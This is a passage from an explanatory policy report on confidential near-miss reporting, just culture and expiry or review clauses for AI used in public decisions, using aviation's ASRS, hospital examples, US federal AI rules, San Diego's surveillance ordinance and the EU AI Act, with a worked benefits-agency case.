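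The FAA, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in the spring of 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it recognized that this would discourage people from trusting the program. That August it agreed that NASA, which has no power over pilots, would receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

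1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They may phone the reporter if something is unclear.
3. The analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved. They send the strip back to the reporter as a dated receipt, keep no copy of it, and destroy the original report. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.
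4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it. In 2023, for example, a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA promised a correction. NASA can't order anyone to act.
5. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

The reporter also gets some protection. Under the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, but it does act on violations it learns about in other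 ways, and the pilot can then use the receipt to prove they sent the report on time.

Pilots sometimes report out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity, as AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* notes. The warning is just as useful either way. But the FAA and NASA introduced the confidentiality, the waiver and the neutral recipient at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributes to reporting.

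### Two million reports and no accident rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000, with a total of over 2.3 million. In its first three months in 1976, according to Charles Billings of NASA, it issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or one for every 11. Recipients answered 108 of those alerts and were acting on 70. In February 2026, a quieter month than usual, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246. The rate has probably fallen because many reports now describe hazards that NASA already knows about, though busier analysts might also issue fewer alerts.

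These figures don't measure how safe flying is. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, attributes the rise in Swiss reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture.

A count of reports is as ambiguous as the agency's count of corrections, because it depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how many near misses occur. Suppose the agency has 200 near misses in a month and staff report 5 percent of them. In the same month a year later, it has 100 and staff report 20 percent. Reports have doubled from 10 to 20, while near misses have halved. A manager who treats reports as a measure of failure would punish the team even though it had improved.

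The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects similar reports from charter and business flights, finds them useful for showing where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed (ACSF, 2026). The agency should use its reports the same way, to discover kinds of error nobody had thought of. It needs planted errors and random rechecks to measure error rates. *Incident reporting and patient safety* describes counts of reports in hospitals as uninformative "except as an index of the staff's willingness to report", so if a team that used to send five reports a month sends none, somebody should ask why.

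### Where just culture draws the line

Confidentiality protects people who report near misses only until someone works out who they are, so an organization also has to decide how it will treat people who admit mistakes. Under a policy called just culture, it disciplines people only for recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious danger. It usually supports people who make honest mistakes and coaches those who take a risky shortcut because they don't see the danger or believe the risk is justified.

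An organization should respond to a mistake based on "the quality of the choice" behind it (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 2011), regardless of the harm that follows. A caseworker who skims a file has made the same choice whether a colleague catches the mistake or a family loses its rent money.

Suppose the benefits agency sets a quota of 13 decisions a day, and a caseworker approves a draft that wrongly refuses a seasonal worker's claim. The right response depends on what the caseworker did.

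| What the caseworker did | Category | Fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file but misunderstood which months the rule covers | Honest mistake | Support the caseworker, and have the software display the months beside the sum |
| Skimmed the file, as everyone on the team does to reach 13 | Risky behavior | Discuss the danger, and change the quota |
| Saw that the income was wrong and approved the draft anyway | Recklessness | Consider discipline, but find out what happens to people who miss the quota |

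Drift makes skimming common, and it is difficult to decide whether to punish it. At 45 minutes each, 13 cases would take nearly ten hours. The caseworker could not both meet the quota and read the files, so the manager who set the quota in effect decided that everyone would skim. It helps to ask whether a competent colleague under the same quota would have done the same. If so, punishing this caseworker will probably make others less likely to report near misses, and it will not make them read more carefully.

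Somebody also has to decide which row a case belongs in. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues object in *Restorative Just Culture* that the usual policy leaves this unresolved, and that a person's rank influences what the organization accepts as just. At the agency, a team leader who enforces the quota has an interest in finding the caseworker careless, so someone outside the team should decide.

### Fear stops reports quickly

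In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors prosecuted three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon, controllers then filed half as many incident reports. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes other confidential systems where reports fell sharply or stopped after court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had filed them. Amsterdam is a single before-and-after case, but reporting halved there even though the court imposed no penalty.

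Some evidence suggests that people resume reporting when the law protects them. In 2001 Denmark made it illegal for its aviation authority to disclose reports and barred prosecutions based on them. A paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years.

An employer can't promise staff who report errors that they won't be prosecuted, because its policy doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse, of criminally negligent homicide after she gave a patient the wrong drug. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that nurses already feared being blamed individually for faults in the system, and that hospital leaders now had to restore faith in just culture. An employer should therefore promise protection only in matters it controls, such as pay, promotion and discipline.

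### What happened when hospitals adopted just culture

Adopting a just culture policy seems to change little by itself. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, combined a survey of 270 US hospitals, 211 of which had adopted just culture, with the hospitals' public quality ratings and staff surveys on safety culture. More than half of the hospitals reported that just culture had helped, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. But respondents reported no decrease in punishment for errors, and adoption was not associated with the quality ratings.

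Physician's Weekly mentions a partial exception. In the 33 hospitals that rated the policy's effect as strongly positive, doctors' reviews of one another's work were somewhat better. Well-run hospitals may simply handle both the policy and the reviews well. The study compares hospitals that chose to adopt the policy with those that didn't, and a hospital can easily adopt a policy that its managers ignore.

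Mersey Care, an NHS mental health trust based in Liverpool, went further and from 2016 replaced much of its disciplinary process with a "restorative" one, in which the people involved in an incident meet to discuss who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. It stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from its policies, and began reviewing incidents within 72 hours instead of five working days.

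Kaur and colleagues found that disciplinary and suspension cases in two of the trust's units fell from 66 to 37, while reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 percent a year between 2014 and 2017. They interpret the increase in reports as a sign of trust, assuming that the real number of incidents stayed about the same. However, the period begins before the program did, so something else may have caused part of the increase. They also estimate that the program saved about £2.5 million, but this figure assumes that the program caused half of the fall in costs.

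The later figures look even better, but they mostly confirm that managers opened fewer investigations, as they had decided to do. The Social Partnership Forum, which brings together NHS employers and unions, reports 143 disciplinary investigations in 2014, when the trust had 3,500 staff, and 28 in 2019, when it had more than 8,000. Two of the five people who wrote the study worked for the trust, which now teaches courses on the method with Northumbria University (2020). NHS England (2021) adds that some parts of the trust had embraced the change more than others.

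Mersey Care's experience is still more encouraging than Edwards' results, plausibly because its staff could see that managers had stopped suspending people, whereas staff elsewhere may have seen only a new policy document. But the published figures cover reports, discipline and costs, and do not show whether patients came to less harm.

### Collecting reports without learning from them

A hospital that gets plenty of reports may not become safer. Many hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases but not the investigators who follow up the reports. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to one national NHS system were patient falls, and another thousand reports of ordinary falls are unlikely to contain anything new. Billings, who had seen aviation's system from the start, complained that people expected fixes to emerge "simply from the act of collecting incidents".

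When staff keep reporting the same fault, the organization isn't acting on their reports, and they will eventually notice and stop. An office can avoid this by accepting only as many reports as it can investigate and by telling each reporter what happened next. It could also let the reporter help investigate, since a caseworker who spotted the seasonal-income error would probably know which other files to check.

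Like objections, reports should bypass the reporter's own manager, who may filter out bad news or use it against the person who reported it.

### What counts as a near miss when AI drafts the work

An office that asks for a report on every AI mistake will get too many to read. In the early months, when the agency's caseworkers checked drafts carefully, they corrected 72 a week. Reporting every correction, at ten minutes each, would have taken 12 hours a week, and the software already counted the corrections.

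A more workable definition of a near miss is an AI error, or a change in the AI's behavior, that could have harmed someone and that the normal check missed or caught only by luck. Staff should also report any fault that keeps coming back, even if they catch it every time. Without that addition, the seasonal-income error would have gone unreported, because caseworkers caught it in their normal checks.

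| What happens | Report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reads the file, finds a wrong sum and corrects the draft | Not the first time | The check worked |
| The same kind of mistake turns up again | Yes | It is probably in other people's files too |
| A caseworker spots a wrong refusal only because the applicant happens to phone | Yes | The next applicant may not phone |
| A caseworker approves a wrong refusal, and a second officer reverses it before the letter goes out | Yes | One of the two checks failed |
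| Drafts start leaving out applicants' savings after a model update | Yes, even if every decision so far is right | The system changed without the agency deciding that it should |

A change to the prompt, the standing instructions that the office gives the model, should be treated as an update. Rewording one sentence can alter thousands of drafts, and the person who does it may not think of it as changing the system. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), a guide for American hospitals from the Joint Commission and CHAI, lists "major performance degradation after an update" among the ways AI can contribute to a near miss, along with unsafe recommendations and biased outputs.

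### A specimen report

Long forms discourage people from reporting, but nobody can investigate an AI error without knowing which version of the model made it. The software can solve most of this problem by filling in what it already knows. A report from the benefits agency might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2; prompt last edited March 3 | Software |
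| Input | New claim from a seasonal farm worker; copy of the file attached, with names removed | Software |
| AI output | Refuse: income of €2,000 a month is above the €1,400 limit | Software |
| Reviewer action | Approved the draft; reversed the decision next morning, before the letter went out | Software |
| What was wrong | The draft averaged only the six months she worked. Over the full twelve she earned €1,000 a month and qualifies | Caseworker |
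| How the error was found | By luck: she phoned about a change of address and mentioned having no work in winter | Caseworker |
| Conditions | Eleventh case of the day; I opened the draft before the file | Caseworker |
| Seen before? | Twice this month; corrected both times | Caseworker |
| Same fault elsewhere | In 23 of 300 recent seasonal claims | Investigator |
| Action | Staff decide seasonal claims without the AI from March 20; provider to reply by March 27 | Investigator |

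The caseworker writes only four short answers, which should take a few minutes. First accounts of an incident are often wrong, so the effort is better spent on investigating. The "Conditions" entry is the most useful to anyone worried about drift, because it records that people no longer read the file first. But the caseworker is also admitting to a shortcut there, and few would do so if their team leader were going to read it.

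### What AI changes

An AI fault can recur across many files and users, which makes it easier to discover. Suppose a fault affects 20 of the agency's 2,000 files each week, and caseworkers notice 8 of these errors and have a 5 percent chance of reporting each one. The agency then has a 34 percent chance of receiving a report in the first week and an 81 percent chance within four weeks. If caseworkers reported 20 percent of the errors they noticed, the chance in the first week would be 83 percent. These figures assume that each caseworker decides independently, so they will be too high if people think a colleague has already reported the fault.

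A single report is reason enough to search the files for the same fault. Unless someone warns them, other agencies that use the system won't know about the fault, just as TWA's pilots in 1974 didn't know about a hazard that United had already reported to its own pilots. A fault that nobody notices will produce no reports, however many files it affects.

Often only the provider can find the cause of an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who monitor the system as a whole and can redesign or retrain it. A caseworker can see that a sum is wrong, but can't tell whether the model misread the rule, the prompt misstated it or the software sent the wrong pages of the file. The agency can test the prompt and the software, but it needs the provider to test the model, and the provider may have replaced the model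 by the time it investigates. That is a good reason to save the exact input and model version with each report. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals agree on a channel for reporting such problems to vendors and hearing about updates. An agency should also record how often its provider replies and fixes something, as NASA did with its first 130 alerts.

Logs make anonymity harder. The agency can delete the caseworker's name from a report, but anyone with access to the logs can use the case number and time to find who approved the draft. Aviation has had a similar problem with automatic recordings of flight data. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, notes that it was unclear how immunity for reports applied to incidents the recordings had already revealed, and that this uncertainty might affect what crews reported.

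The FAA's waiver protects pilots who report a violation even when the FAA also learns of it from another source. The agency could likewise promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake or a common shortcut that they report within ten days, whatever the logs show. The person who receives the reports should remove case numbers and times before sharing them, and managers should not be able to search the logs to identify the author. In a team of five, colleagues will often guess who wrote a report, so the promise about discipline matters more than the anonymity.

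Logs can also prompt reports. Some airlines encourage crews to write an account when the flight recordings trigger an alert. Similarly, the agency's software could detect every decision that someone reversed within a month and prompt the caseworker to write two sentences about it. This would catch near misses that people forget to report, though not the ones where nobody realized the decision was wrong.

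### Reporting schemes for AI

Health care has a fairly concrete plan for AI reporting. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) develops guidance on AI in medicine. In September 2025 they published the first installment of their joint work (CHAI, 2025). They recommend that hospitals record AI-related events in their existing incident systems, remove identifying details, and voluntarily send the reports to an independent organization that can look for patterns and share them. Hospitals could send them to the Patient Safety Organizations that already collect confidential reports of medical errors. If the AI is a regulated medical device, hospitals would also use the Food and Drug Administration's reporting process.

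This approach follows the aviation model by sending reports to an independent recipient and hiding identities, and it avoids creating another form. But the guidance describes CHAI's own registry for health AI as "upcoming" and gives no figures on how many hospitals report AI events or what anyone has fixed as a result. It also doesn't offer hospital staff anything like the FAA's waiver. The Joint Commission and CHAI favor voluntary reporting partly because it avoids new regulation, whereas ASRS works alongside a regulator that can punish pilots but agrees to waive penalties when they report. Without that incentive, hospitals may get reports mainly from staff who were already willing to speak up.

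For companies that develop AI, Barkett and colleagues propose anonymous, no-fault reporting modeled on ASRS. The EU AI Act requires some incident reports, but these concern serious harm rather than near misses.

Organizations outside health care could start with a smaller arrangement. For example, several benefits agencies that use the same system could send their reports to a university or an audit office that has no power over their staff and doesn't sell the software. The recipient would remove the names of people and agencies, warn the other users, and ask the provider for an explanation. The agencies should agree on this with the provider when they buy the system, because a contract that forbids customers to discuss faults would force each agency to discover them alone.

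## Should a decision to automate expire?

Near-miss reports help an organization fix faults in an AI system, but they rarely prompt anyone to ask whether to keep using it. The benefits agency's twelve-month pilot continued past its end date because nobody had decided whether to keep it. A sunset clause ends permission to use the AI on a set date unless someone decides to renew it, so anyone who wants to keep the system has to make a fresh case before then.

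To help enforce the pilot's end date, the agency could have signed a contract that ended the same day or had its IT staff set caseworkers' access to expire.

A scheduled review is easier to ignore if the decision to automate has no expiry date. The agency would have to assess the AI system in month twelve, but if managers were too busy, the system would keep running.

A change in the model, its purpose or the caseload can also trigger a review. The extension to renewals in month fifteen should have triggered one. So should the loss of ten caseworkers in month nine, which weakened the human review without altering the software. Triggers catch a sudden change long before an annual review would, but they tend to miss drift because each step looks too small to count. For decisions that seriously affect people, an organization probably needs both an expiry date and a list of changes that bring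 it forward.

### Fifty years of sunset laws

American states have put expiry dates on their own agencies since Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976. By 1982, 36 states had some version of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), by the campaign group Common Cause, reports that a third of them had already extended their laws to more agencies. Reviews are typically four to twelve years apart, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*, and legislative staff or state auditors usually conduct them.

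States' enthusiasm for sunset laws didn't last. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* reports that South Dakota suspended its law in 1979 and that another state repealed its law in 1998. The Congressional Research Service describes the states' experience as mixed, with some repealing their laws and others substantially rewriting them. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that research on whether the laws work is also mixed.

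Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025) explains that an agency ceases to exist on a date set in state law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the commission reviews the agency and recommends changes.

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas conducted 603 reviews and abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7 percent). It abolished another 54 (9 percent) through mergers or by transferring their work elsewhere. Many bodies are no longer subject to abolition, including nine of the 12 that the commission reviewed in the 2024–25 round.

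The reviews seem to matter more for the changes they produce. Since 2001, 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. Legislators might have made some of those changes anyway, but an agency that needs a bill to survive has a strong reason to cooperate.

The commission reports $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1977, and a return of $17 for every dollar the state has given it since 1985. These figures imply a cost of about $65 million, or a little over $100,000 a review, excluding the agencies' time. The commission has an obvious interest in a high estimate of its value. Even so, the cost looks modest for reviewing a whole state agency, but it would be far too much for reviewing a chatbot.

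People also add their own projects to a bill that has to pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used renewal bills to make agencies bigger. A manager or vendor could similarly attach an expansion to the renewal of an AI system. The benefits agency should therefore decide whether to keep the AI for new claims before it considers using it for anything else.

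A renewal can also make a measure harder to remove, because its supporters can point to a recent approval. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* quotes a critic of security laws who argues that sunset clauses entrench harsh measures instead of limiting them. That risk is greatest when the people renewing a measure learn nothing new about it.

### Canada reviews, but nothing expires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, before using the system. The department must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. For systems acquired after April 1, 2020, the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant modification requires a new assessment.

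This approach combines scheduled and triggered review but sets no end date for any system. If a department forgets to update its assessment, the department breaks the rules, but the system keeps running.

The government also reviews the directive itself, which keeps the rules current as the technology changes quickly. In 2023 it set the interval between reviews at two years, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that after the fourth review, the government strengthened senior officials' accountability and the requirements for testing and monitoring. There seem to be no figures on how many systems departments have stopped because of a review.

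### The American deadline

The United States went further in April 2025 with the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which ordered independent reviews of federal AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put minimum practices in place for each such use, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. They had to safely stop any use that didn't comply by then.

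A chief AI officer who waives a requirement must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

An agency that met this one-time deadline can keep using the AI indefinitely, as long as it monitors the system and updates the assessment from time to time. The memo's only true sunset clause applies to the council of chief AI officers, which ends after five years unless the budget office extends it.

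FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, excluding defense and intelligence. About 430 of these, or 12 percent, were high-impact. There seems to be no official count of what the AI risk management deadline changed, but a partial count can be made from two other FedScoop articles, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and a later one on a single department, *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

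| What happened | Uses identified | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agency retired a high-impact use or moved it back to before deployment | 8 | Veterans Affairs (4), Homeland Security (3), State (1) |
| Agency moved a working high-impact tool back to "pilot" | 1 | Homeland Security |
| Agency relabeled a use as not high-impact | At least 5 | Energy (2), Homeland Security (at least 2), Environmental Protection Agency (1) |
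| Agency waived a requirement | 1 | Energy |
| Agency kept a high-impact use and filled in the compliance fields | 90 at one department | Veterans Affairs |

Those eight uses are about 2 percent of the high-impact uses, and even that may overstate the deadline's effect. The State Department's use was listed as a pilot earlier in the year, and it is unclear why Homeland Security retired its three. One of the three, in use since 2019, scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The true total may be higher, though, because the Labor Department and NASA reported dropping or pausing uses that didn't comply but didn't say how many. The 2025 inventory lists about 9 percent of all uses as retired, but projects end for many reasons.

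The duty to stop was also weak in practice. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet the requirements after the deadline. Homeland Security, which had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, didn't publish its updated inventory until July.

Relabeling a system was an easier way to escape review. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased what it had published about the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate tool back to a pilot after reporting that it had been operational since September 2025. If an organization can avoid a review by calling a working system a pilot, people will do so. The benefits agency's system was officially a pilot for at least twelve months while it decided every new claim.

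In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that this advice rests partly on an official independently reviewing the evidence before adopting the AI's work. But after a year of mostly correct recommendations, that review may no longer be independent. Classifying the AI as not high-impact removes the required monitoring in exactly the cases where someone needs to check whether the official still reads the evidence. A benefits agency could make the same argument because a caseworker approves every draft.

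According to FedScoop, the Small Business Administration told auditors that none of the 21 AI uses on its 2024 list was running by March 2025, before the federal deadline existed. It said it had decommissioned or paused some, partly to check them against new executive orders, and had never deployed others. Stopping every use at once is easiest when little work depends on the AI. The agency later reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general called for better classification in September 2026, according to Bracken (2026) in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

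### San Diego's backlog

San Diego's rules on surveillance technology come closer to a sunset clause. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, mainly to study traffic and parking. In 2018 the police began using the cameras to solve crimes. Such a change of purpose should trigger a review, but the cameras stayed on until public protest got them switched off in 2020. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article on the website of PANA, a group that opposed the cameras.

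In August 2022 San Diego's city council passed an ordinance that required its approval for all surveillance technology, old and new. City departments had one year to get approval for what they already used, and they listed more than 300 technologies, according to StateScoop. Near the end of that year, none had reached the council, according to KPBS (2023). The council voted unanimously to postpone the deadline to September 2026 and also narrowed the definition of surveillance. By January 2024 it had approved only a handful of technologies, according to KPBS (2024). Later that year it exempted some databases and security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

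The review workload was unmanageable from the start. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) told staff to submit at least one existing technology a month. At that minimum pace, 300 technologies would take 25 years. The ordinance also requires an annual report on each approved technology so that the council can decide whether to let its use continue. For 300 technologies, that would be nearly six reports a week.

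The ordinance also sets opposite defaults for when a reviewer fails to act. If the advisory board takes no action within 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice. If the council hasn't approved an existing technology within four meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it. An organization should choose these defaults deliberately, because busy reviewers will often let them take effect.

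San Diego did end one major use in 2026, when the council voted 7–0 on November 16 to shut down about 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers. Most police officers lost access by noon the next day. The shutdown came from a vote rather than an expiry date, after a long public campaign and around the time it emerged that an officer may have misused the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Nobody seems to have published how many of the other technologies the city had approved or switched off when the grace period ended in September.

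### Why renewal becomes automatic

A sunset clause works by threatening to end something, and the threat weakens once an organization can't manage without that thing. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department IT official, said that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff or contractors to do it. He would let AI agents run without a person only under tight technical controls (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Those controls might prevent a security breach, but they wouldn't enable anyone to do the agents' work. If a manager at such a department has to choose between renewing the AI and stopping the service, the manager will renew the AI.

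The vendor may also hold most of the evidence about whether the system still works. A customer that never tested the system or kept its own logs has to ask the vendor. New federal contracts must let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate the AI they buy, according to the National Law Review. This right is useful only if the agency exercises it well before the renewal date, because it can't reconstruct a year of missing tests in the last week.

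Finally, too many decisions can expire at once. The federal government and San Diego each set one deadline for everything already in use. Texas staggers its reviews and has averaged about 25 per two-year round since 1977. Suppose an organization has 60 uses of AI and a challenge unit that can review four a month. If all 60 expire on the same day, the unit needs 15 months to review them, and it will either approve files unread or extend the deadline. If the dates are spread over two years, the unit reviews two or three a month and has some time left for urgent changes.

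The events that trigger a review should be chosen with the same care. Agencies' 2025 inventories included 102 uses that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive (2026). If every update to a shared model required a full review of each use, a single update could lead to dozens of reviews. It would be better to run a short test on each use after an update and open a full review only where the results got worse.

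An organization can reduce the workload further by setting expiry dates only on decisions to automate serious tasks. A tool that sorts internal email can stay on a list with a named owner and no expiry date.

### The renewal file

The impact assessment in M-25-21 is a good starting point for a renewal file because it must include expected benefits, costs, likely harms, the schedule for reassessment, an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. Some European deployers could also use the impact assessment that the EU AI Act requires. Both assessments are mainly designed for the start of a project, so a renewal file also needs a comparison with what the organization originally believed.

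The benefits agency could have prepared the following file in month eleven, had it tested its reviewers from the beginning.

| Entry | When the agency authorized the pilot | Month eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about review | Caseworkers read the file first and take 45 minutes; a second officer rechecks one decision in ten | Caseworkers open the draft first and take 34 minutes; the officer rechecks one in thirty |
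| Wrong decisions, by group | Not measured | Seasonal workers: 24 in 300. Everyone else: 6 in 300 |
| Reviewer tests | Caught 90 of 100 planted errors | Caught 40 of 100 |
| Fallback | 40 caseworkers can decide all 2,000 weekly claims by hand | 30 caseworkers can decide 1,500 |
| Cost of exit | Small, since the staff are still there | Ten new caseworkers, and a growing backlog until they are trained |
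| Who signs | Senior management, collectively | The director, by name |

The agency has to sample each group separately. If seasonal workers make one claim in twenty, a random sample of 300 decisions will include only about 15 of theirs, of which probably just one will be wrong. The overall error rate of about 2.4 percent would look tolerable even though the rate for seasonal workers was 8 percent.

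The exit entry should estimate the effects of a partial exit as well as a full one. If the agency stopped using the AI altogether and took four months to hire and train staff, about 8,500 people would be waiting by the end. If it took just the seasonal claims away from the AI, it would need only about half of one caseworker's time, because there are about 100 of these claims a week and each would take 11 minutes longer.

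Abandoning an AI system also has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. When San Diego shut down its license plate readers, it kept the data that police had already saved as evidence and arranged for the vendor to delete the rest. Deletion protects privacy, but a benefits agency that deleted its logs would lose the means to find people it had wrongly refused. Before the contract ends, the agency should copy the records those people would need for an appeal.

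The file also shows, as the monthly reports did not, that all the staff time the agency had saved came from weaker review. Careful review takes 45 minutes, as long as deciding a claim by hand, so restoring it would require ten more caseworkers, the same number the agency would need if it stopped using the AI.

The agency may still have good reason to keep the AI. If caseworkers working alone would get one claim in ten wrong, a fully staffed agency without the AI would issue 200 wrong decisions a week. With the AI, the agency issues about 48 under the current light review and would issue about 8 under careful review. The director has to decide whether to pay ten salaries to prevent those 40 wrong decisions a week. It would be reasonable to take seasonal claims off the AI immediately and renew its use for the rest for six months, on condition that the hiring starts now.

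These numbers are also an argument against an abrupt expiry. If the system switched off overnight because someone forgot the date, applicants would be worse off. When Colorado's legislature fails to renew a regulatory agency, the agency gets a year to wind up, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. A year is too long to keep issuing wrong refusals, but the benefits agency could allow four months. In that time it would hire staff, move claims off the AI in stages and not extend the system to new uses.

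Preparing the file once a year would take about 525 hours, mostly to rework 600 decisions, which is less than half of one week's casework. An office that has skipped even one quarterly day without the AI may still be tempted to skip this too, so the end date has to bind people who would rather not prepare the file.

M-25-21 encourages agencies to have the official who is responsible for a program's results accept its risks. At the benefits agency that would be the head of operations, who also has to clear the backlog. The director should sign the renewal instead, after reading the challenge unit's comments, and send a copy to the board. The text above the signature should state how many wrong decisions the agency expects to issue each week under the renewal's terms.

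## What does the EU AI Act require of organizations that use AI, and would it slow drift?

Nothing described so far would legally oblige the benefits agency to test its reviewers or let its authorization lapse. The European Union's AI Act might, because it puts duties on deployers as well as providers, but none of the duties most relevant to drift requires a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and those duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

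### Which systems the strict rules cover

Most of the Act's duties concern two kinds of "high-risk" systems. Some are part of products that safety law already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. The others are standalone systems used for purposes on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit. The list also includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, so it covers the agency's system.

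A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The agency's system works out whether an applicant qualifies, which is the assessment itself, though the vendor might argue that this is preparatory because a caseworker approves every draft. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its summary *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers anticipate.

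A deployer can also become a provider by accident. If an office buys a general chatbot to summarize letters and gradually starts using it to assess eligibility, it has changed the tool's purpose to a high-risk one. It then takes on the provider's duties, including a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, the original provider must share documents and known faults, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This rule is a strong reason not to let a tool's use expand unnoticed, but it works only if somebody at the office knows which uses count as high-risk.

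### The delay, and the systems it leaves out

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to change that date and came into force six days before it.

| What the rule covers | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, for every provider and deployer | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
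| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterward |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national regulators. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own decision that the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. That was probably wise, because people have little reason to hurry preparations if the start date moves back until they are finished.

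The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterward, and the new duties don't apply to the provider or its customers until the design changes significantly. An insurer could buy a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet any of these duties. The exemption also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor.

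Drift in human review would never end the exemption, because it doesn't alter the system's design. None of the ways the benefits agency loosened its review required a change to the software. If the agency had bought its system in January 2026, its eighteen months of drift would have ended before the duties began. It could then have waited until August 2030 to comply.

### A weaker duty to train

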